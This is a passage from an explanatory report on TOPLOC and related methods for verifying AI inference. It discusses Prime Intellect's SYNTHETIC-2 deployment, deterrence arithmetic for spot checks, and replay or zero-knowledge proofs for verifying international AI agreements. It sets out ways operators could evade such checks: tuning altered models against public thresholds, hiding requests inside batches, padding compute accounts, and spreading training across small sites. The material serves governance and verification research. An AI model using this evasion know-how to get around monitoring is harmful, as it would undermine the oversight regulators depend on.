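The verifier also needs the weights and must know exactly how the provider's software samples. Anyone can check an open model today by requesting its most likely token every time, which involves no randomness, but a dishonest provider could run the proper model for those requests alone. Karvonen and colleagues emphasise, in the abstract of the version listed for ICML 2026, that a shared seed lets a verifier check any logged request afterwards. They did not test speculative decoding.

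Prime Intellect had announced the same idea five months before Token-DiFR, as part of TOPLOC v2. The new version uses reproducible Gumbel noise and, according to Prime Intellect, estimates the original sampling with "a quantifiable margin of error" on different GPU types and software. The company promised a paper within a couple of weeks and still described it as "coming soon" in July 2025. The paper does not seem to have appeared. Plushcap, which indexes company blogs, lists Prime Intellect's posts up to July 2026, and none of the titles announces it. The margin of error is therefore still unknown, and the Token-DiFR results are the best available guide to how well such a check can work.

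### SYNTHETIC-2 and models split across machines

TOPLOC v2 was first used in SYNTHETIC-2, a project to generate a public dataset of worked solutions. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports four million samples from 1,253 GPUs, which joined over three days. More than half of the GPUs, at least 736, were H100s or H200s in eight-GPU data-centre machines.

The largest model in the project, DeepSeek-R1-0528, is too big for most of these machines. Prime Intellect split it into stages of consecutive layers and gave each worker in a group one stage. A worker receives activations from the one before it, runs its own layers and passes the results on. The last worker picks the next token and sends it back to the first.

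When several workers contribute to each answer, a single proof no longer identifies who is at fault. In TOPLOC v2, the verifier first checks the final output. The last activations depend on every earlier stage, so a match counts as evidence that every worker was honest, and the whole group gets its reward. If the check fails, the verifier replays the proofs one stage at a time until it finds the first worker whose output doesn't fit its input, and that worker loses its reward. The verifier looks for the first one because every later worker was given incorrect values.

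This saves a lot of checking when most groups are honest. It also means the tolerance of the final check applies to each member of the group. If only one of eight workers quantizes its layers, the last activations will probably shift less than if the whole model were quantized, and TOPLOC's fixed thresholds already miss many cases of whole-model quantization. Prime Intellect has not published tests of this situation.

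The company says that checking a proof cost on average 25 times less than repeating the inference. This is a much larger saving than Karvonen and colleagues' three to five times, perhaps because generation is unusually expensive when workers pass activations to each other over the public internet, which leaves their GPUs idle much of the time.

### Thirty-seven penalties

In its one published count of penalties, Prime Intellect reports that TOPLOC's false positive rate in SYNTHETIC-2 was "just 0.000925 %", or 37 slashes. The percentage is 37 divided by four million. Jaghouar and colleagues give no count of rejected files or removed workers for INTELLECT-2.

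The SYNTHETIC-2 false positive rate is hard to interpret. A false positive is an honest provider's output that the verifier wrongly rejects, so Prime Intellect must have counted all 37 penalized workers as honest, but it doesn't explain how it knew they were. If it was right, TOPLOC caught no cheats in four million samples. The true false positive rate was lower if some of the 37 were cheating. The number of samples checked is also uncertain. If validators checked only a random tenth of them, as they may have done to save time, the rate per checked sample would be ten times as high.

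Even so, this is the best available evidence that TOPLOC rarely rejects honest work. The original tests could not rule out a false positive rate of 0.75 percent. At that rate, validators would have wrongly rejected about 300 samples even if they had checked only one in a hundred.

The count doesn't measure how many cheats went unnoticed. To measure that, Prime Intellect would have needed to plant dishonest workers and see how many the validators caught.

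### How much checking is enough

Validators can check a small random share of the work and still make cheating unprofitable. Suppose that a worker saves an amount *s* on each batch by cheating. The validator checks a share *q* of batches, and each check catches a cheat with probability *d*. A worker who gets caught loses the reward *R* for the batch and also pays a penalty *P*. On average, honesty pays when

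*q* × *d* × (*R* + *P*) > *s*.

For example, with a reward of 1, a penalty of 9 and a saving of 0.4, if every check catches a cheat, the validator needs *q* × 10 > 0.4, so checking just over 4 percent of batches is enough. The table shows how much this share depends on the other numbers. The 62 percent is the detection rate that Baser and colleagues measured for 4-bit computation passed off as 16-bit.

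| Penalty | Chance that a check catches the cheat | Share of batches to check |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 100% | just over 4% |
| 9 | 62% | about 6.5% |
| 0 | 100% | just over 40% |
| 0 | 62% | about 65% |

A large penalty can deter cheating even with a mediocre detector, but not with one that almost never catches it. With these numbers, if a check catches a cheat less than 4 percent of the time, cheating is profitable even when the validator checks everything. The original TOPLOC may fall below that rate on text that the model did not choose.

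The penalty also has to be collectable. A worker who has left no deposit and can come back under a new name has only the unpaid reward to lose, as in the last two rows. Jaghouar and colleagues don't give the size of INTELLECT-2's penalties or the share of files it checked, so the formula can't be applied to that run. The formula also assumes that workers cheat to save money, but someone who wanted to spoil the model might be willing to pay the penalty.

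### After SYNTHETIC-2

Prime Intellect seems to have made little use of TOPLOC since then. Its next model, INTELLECT-3, came out in November 2025 with 106 billion parameters. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe two months of training on a cluster of 512 H200 GPUs and don't mention TOPLOC. Prime Intellect's announcement, also titled *INTELLECT-3*, doesn't list it among the infrastructure either. The only link is indirect, through the SYNTHETIC-2 dataset, which INTELLECT-3's coding exercises drew on heavily.

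In 2026 the company's main new product was Lab, a service for customers who want to train their own models. Prime Intellect's *Introducing Lab* (February 2026) and *Releasing Lab* (May 2026) don't mention TOPLOC. Prime Intellect manages the machines that generate Lab's rollouts, so it has no untrusted providers to check. This doesn't count against the method, but it means the published record of TOPLOC in use comes from a few months in 2025.

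Going back to volunteers' machines might also require new work. INTELLECT-3's software updates the weights while rollouts are being generated, so up to eight versions of the model can contribute to one answer. Senghaas and colleagues found that each training step took more than twice as long without these mid-rollout updates. A verifier who replayed such an answer with a single version of the weights would not reproduce the activations exactly, although the differences might be small enough to pass the check.

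Prime Intellect encountered this problem as a buyer while testing INTELLECT-3 against rival models. Senghaas and colleagues tried to evaluate OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B through OpenRouter, a marketplace for inference, and noticed that the answers were too short for the advertised reasoning effort. They had no TOPLOC proofs to check, because a provider has to agree to make them, so they switched to another provider.

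## What it offers for verifying rules on AI

A law or treaty could force a provider to make TOPLOC proofs, which a customer cannot do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule that states may deploy powerful models widely only after evaluating their risks. Each state would then want evidence that data centres abroad were running the declared models, and each would have reasons to cheat. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) points out that whether such agreements are politically possible can depend on how well the parties can check them.

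The technical tools for verifying rules on AI are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, expects that today a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on for permitted work.

### What an inspector has to establish

Baker and colleagues divide the problem into declared and undeclared uses of computing power. For declared uses, an inspector has to confirm that the models and their outputs were produced the way the operator claims, and that the models have the properties the rules require. The inspector also has to rule out undeclared work in known data centres, in hidden ones and on scattered collections of chips. Their proposals cover only activities that use thousands of AI chips for months.

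Replay helps mainly with declared uses. The data centre's operator takes the provider's role and the inspector takes the verifier's. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, assumes the operator is a "covert adversary", which cheats only when it expects not to get caught. Checking a small share of requests can deter such an operator. Suppose one request in a thousand breaks the rules and the inspector checks 5,000 at random. If a check always recognises a violation, the chance of finding at least one is 99.3 percent.

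### How replay would work

Baker and colleagues include partial re-execution of declared work among their options, using small clusters of computers that both sides can physically secure. Cankaya describes a fuller system in the working draft *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute* (2026). With TOPLOC added, it could work like this:

1. The operator stores each prompt and answer with its TOPLOC proofs.
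2. The inspector receives a cryptographic hash of each record. The hash keeps the contents secret, but the operator can't change the record later without changing the hash.
3. The inspector picks a random sample of the hashes.
4. The operator enters the matching records, along with the model's weights, into a secure cluster.
5. The cluster checks the records against their hashes, runs the model over the text and compares the activations with the TOPLOC proofs.
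6. The inspector sees only the result, in a format that both sides agreed beforehand.

An ordinary hash works in the second step because the stored file it covers doesn't change. Only the fifth step needs the tolerance for rounding.

Both proposals describe replay in general, and neither depends on TOPLOC. Cankaya's main evidence is each model's input and output text. The draft suggests adding "projections or hashes of intermediate activation tensors" to distinguish slightly different computations that produce the same text, and TOPLOC proofs could serve this purpose. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) does name TOPLOC, but as earlier work that can't show whether the model chose the text. That paper studies replay as a way to detect the theft of model weights.

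### What TOPLOC would add

TOPLOC proofs are small enough that a data centre generating a trillion tokens a day would need only about 8 terabytes to store each day's proofs.

TOPLOC also tolerates differences between GPUs, which would help because a small inspection cluster couldn't contain every type of chip in use. Producing the proofs reduces the operator's output by about 1 percent. Cankaya expects acceptance to depend on a verification system costing less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 percent.

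False alarms would be a bigger problem for an inspector than for Prime Intellect, which could penalize a worker and move on. Wrongly accusing a state of cheating could wreck the agreement. At the false positive rate that Prime Intellect reported, an inspector who checked a million answers a day would get about nine false alarms. Cankaya warns that the threat of detection is a weaker deterrent if anomalies can plausibly pass for malfunctions. The draft therefore calls for tests to find the usual causes of false alarms, and for an agreed procedure to investigate each one.

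The operator could also exploit TOPLOC's tolerance. The thresholds are public, so a state or a leading laboratory could build a copy of the inspection system and adjust an altered model in private until it passed. Prime Intellect's volunteers were mostly competing for modest rewards and had much less reason to do this, so TOPLOC's record with them is weak evidence of how it would perform against a state.

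### Work that leaves no record

TOPLOC can check a computation only if the operator hands over a record of it. If some of the GPUs run an undeclared model, every declared answer can still pass the check.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes one remedy, compute accounting. Inspectors add up the declared work they have verified and compare the total with what the chips could have done. If the remaining capacity is too small for a violation, they can rule one out. TOPLOC could help verify the inference part of that total.

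But the total is uncertain, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. A training run that nominally takes 10²⁵ arithmetic operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵. An operator could claim to have repeated calculations that it did only once, and use the freed third of its capacity for something else.

Another approach is to monitor the data centre's connection to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that hashes and timestamps all traffic in and out. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. This should make it hard to run an undeclared chatbot, because its prompts and answers have to pass through the gateway. A secret training run might be harder to spot if its data was already in the data centre.

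Neither approach can find a data centre that the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya's draft leaves hidden sites out of scope. Baker and colleagues would look for them partly through whistleblowers, intelligence agencies and interviews with staff.

TOPLOC doesn't cover training either. It checks activations against a fixed set of weights, whereas training changes the weights at every step. Even in INTELLECT-2, it checked only the rollouts. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a proposal by Shavit for chips that regularly save and hash snapshots of the weights during training, but classes this kind of method as still needing research and development. Cankaya would start by verifying inference and audit finished models until methods for verifying training are ready.

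### Requiring an exact match

An operator can also hide work inside a declared computation, for example by declaring a batch of 31 requests but running 32. The extra request can shift the activations of the other 31 by tiny rounding differences. TOPLOC is designed to tolerate such differences, so all 31 answers pass.

Cankaya's alternative is to reproduce the rounding exactly. In tests with unmodified inference software, repeated runs gave results identical to the last bit when the GPU type, software versions, number format, batch size and number of GPUs sharing each layer's calculations stayed the same. The exceptions were some models with weights quantized to integers, because the software added partial results in whatever order the GPU finished them.

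Most of these conditions stay the same while a service is running. The batch size changes, but the operator can record it as one extra number for each pass through the model. The inspector can then demand an exact match, so an ordinary hash of the activations can replace TOPLOC's polynomial and thresholds.

The inspector may not need the same GPUs. Cankaya built a program that runs on ordinary processors and reproduces the rounding of four types of Nvidia GPU. Most tests covered individual parts of Qwen 3 4B, but one covered a full pass through the model. Qwen 3 4B has four billion parameters, far fewer than the models a treaty would probably target.

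Exact matching can still miss some hidden work. Cankaya found that prefill results no longer changed with batch size for prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, so an undeclared request in such a batch would not change the other requests' activations.

Commenters on Cankaya's draft also questioned whether exact replay is practical. One argued that a single unpredictable component or software update could break it, so operators would have to freeze their software or keep retesting it. Cankaya replied that current inference software is already mostly deterministic, and the commenter accepted this for inference but not for training.

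For a treaty covering a few large operators who must disclose their hardware and software, exact matching looks better than TOPLOC, because it leaves no margin of error for a cheater to exploit.

### Proofs that hide the weights

Exact and approximate replay both require someone to run the model on the original prompt. That is easy with open models, but companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights private, and prompts can contain customers' secrets. Running the replay on a cluster that both sides have secured would reduce the risk of leaks, but Baker and colleagues describe building such a cluster as an open challenge.

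A zero-knowledge proof lets the operator keep the weights secret. The operator first publishes a short fingerprint that commits it to one set of weights. It then makes a proof for each answer, and anyone can check that proof without the weights.

Until recently, cryptographic proofs that a provider ran the claimed model were far too slow. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) cites zkLLM, a 2024 system that took around 15 minutes to produce one proof for a model with up to 13 billion parameters. The paper proposes a faster method, in which the operator commits to all the model's activations and the verifier checks a few random paths through them. This takes milliseconds, but it reveals some information about the model and mainly detects models that behave very differently from the claimed one.

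In November 2026, Anthropic released a much faster zero-knowledge system called FlashProve. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that it makes proofs at about 110 tokens per second on a single H100 GPU for Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model. The only earlier proof for that model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, so FlashProve is more than 5,000 times as fast per token. Checking a proof takes about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor.

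*Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that making the proofs still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested. Replay takes less GPU time than generating the original answer.

This overhead matters less if the operator has to prove only a random sample of its answers. FlashProve makes proofs after the answers are finished, so an inspector could choose the sample after the operator had committed to all its answers. At 110 tokens per second, one H100 would take about 13 hours to prove the 5,000 requests in the earlier example, if each had 1,024 tokens. The inspector would need about a day to check the proofs on one machine. The number of checks depends on how rare a violation the inspector wants to catch, so it doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre.

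FlashProve also limits each request to 1,024 tokens of context, too few for a long document (Razzaq, 2026, *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*). A rival system from Attestable handles about 16,000 tokens on a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B. It makes proofs at 53 tokens per second on one H100, according to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*. Attestable calls these early results and doesn't name the proof system in its launch post.

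Anthropic's team used a proof checker to verify FlashProve's main security guarantees. But Pogorelec reports that the team doesn't promise that the paper, the verified protocol and the running code match. A state that suspected its rival of looking for loopholes would want to confirm that they match first. The design also assumes that the verifier is the user, who already knows the prompt, so an inspector would still need a way to protect other people's prompts.

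Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents such proofs as one possible tool for verifying "AI pacing requirements", rules that would limit how fast companies develop AI. Cankaya's draft also proposes replacing replay with zero-knowledge proofs once they become practical. TOPLOC therefore has at most a temporary role for models with secret weights. But a proof covers only the answers it was made for, so zero-knowledge proofs can't rule out undeclared work any better than TOPLOC can.

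### Could TOPLOC make rules harder to enforce?

TOPLOC might also weaken some rules on AI, because it helps people train models together on computers they don't control. Many rules apply only above a certain amount of training computation, and they are easier to enforce when training happens in large data centres, which regulators can find through power use or satellite images.

Some supporters of decentralized training want to weaken this link. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) argues that a method for training on consumer hardware "attacks this bottleneck directly", because it would let networks of smaller actors build capable models. *Beyond Training* (2026) warns of a similar problem after training, when many small inference sites could together use as much computing power as one large deployment, with each site too small to detect.

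Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, simulated a developer trying to evade such rules. The developer spreads its hardware over many sites, each with at most the computing power of 16 H100s, and connects them through consumer internet. The table gives the cheapest setup found for three limits on training computation. The last column shows how much computation one well-run data centre would need to train an equally good model.

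| Limit, in operations | Sites | Hardware cost | Equivalent in one data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (a proposed international ban) | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁵ (EU AI Act) | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ |
| 10²⁶ (California's SB 53) | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |

Evading the lower limits looks affordable for a company. At the highest limit, the developer gets only about a fifth of the benefit it would get from the same nominal amount of computation in one data centre. This is partly because copies of the model at different sites diverge between updates, and partly because the sites have too little memory for a model of the best size, so the developer has to train a smaller one for longer. For $3.8 billion, it would get roughly what a single data centre could achieve with the computation used for GPT-4, as estimated by the research group Epoch AI. Rahman still considers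 evasion a serious threat and recommends tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and registering clusters by their memory as well as their speed.

TOPLOC would add little to this scenario, because Rahman's developer owns all the hardware and has no outside providers to check. It is more useful when a project borrows GPUs from strangers, though only for checking inference. Inference can be most of the computation in reinforcement learning, and it was about four fifths of the computation in INTELLECT-2. Limits that apply only to pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, would not cover this inference.

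*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that such projects can be hard to spot from their internet traffic. The machines that trained Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1 synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and a developer could lengthen the gap to disguise the pattern.

The projects that have used TOPLOC so far have been small. SYNTHETIC-2 brought together 1,253 GPUs, while Rahman's largest setup would need the equivalent of about 75,000 H100s.
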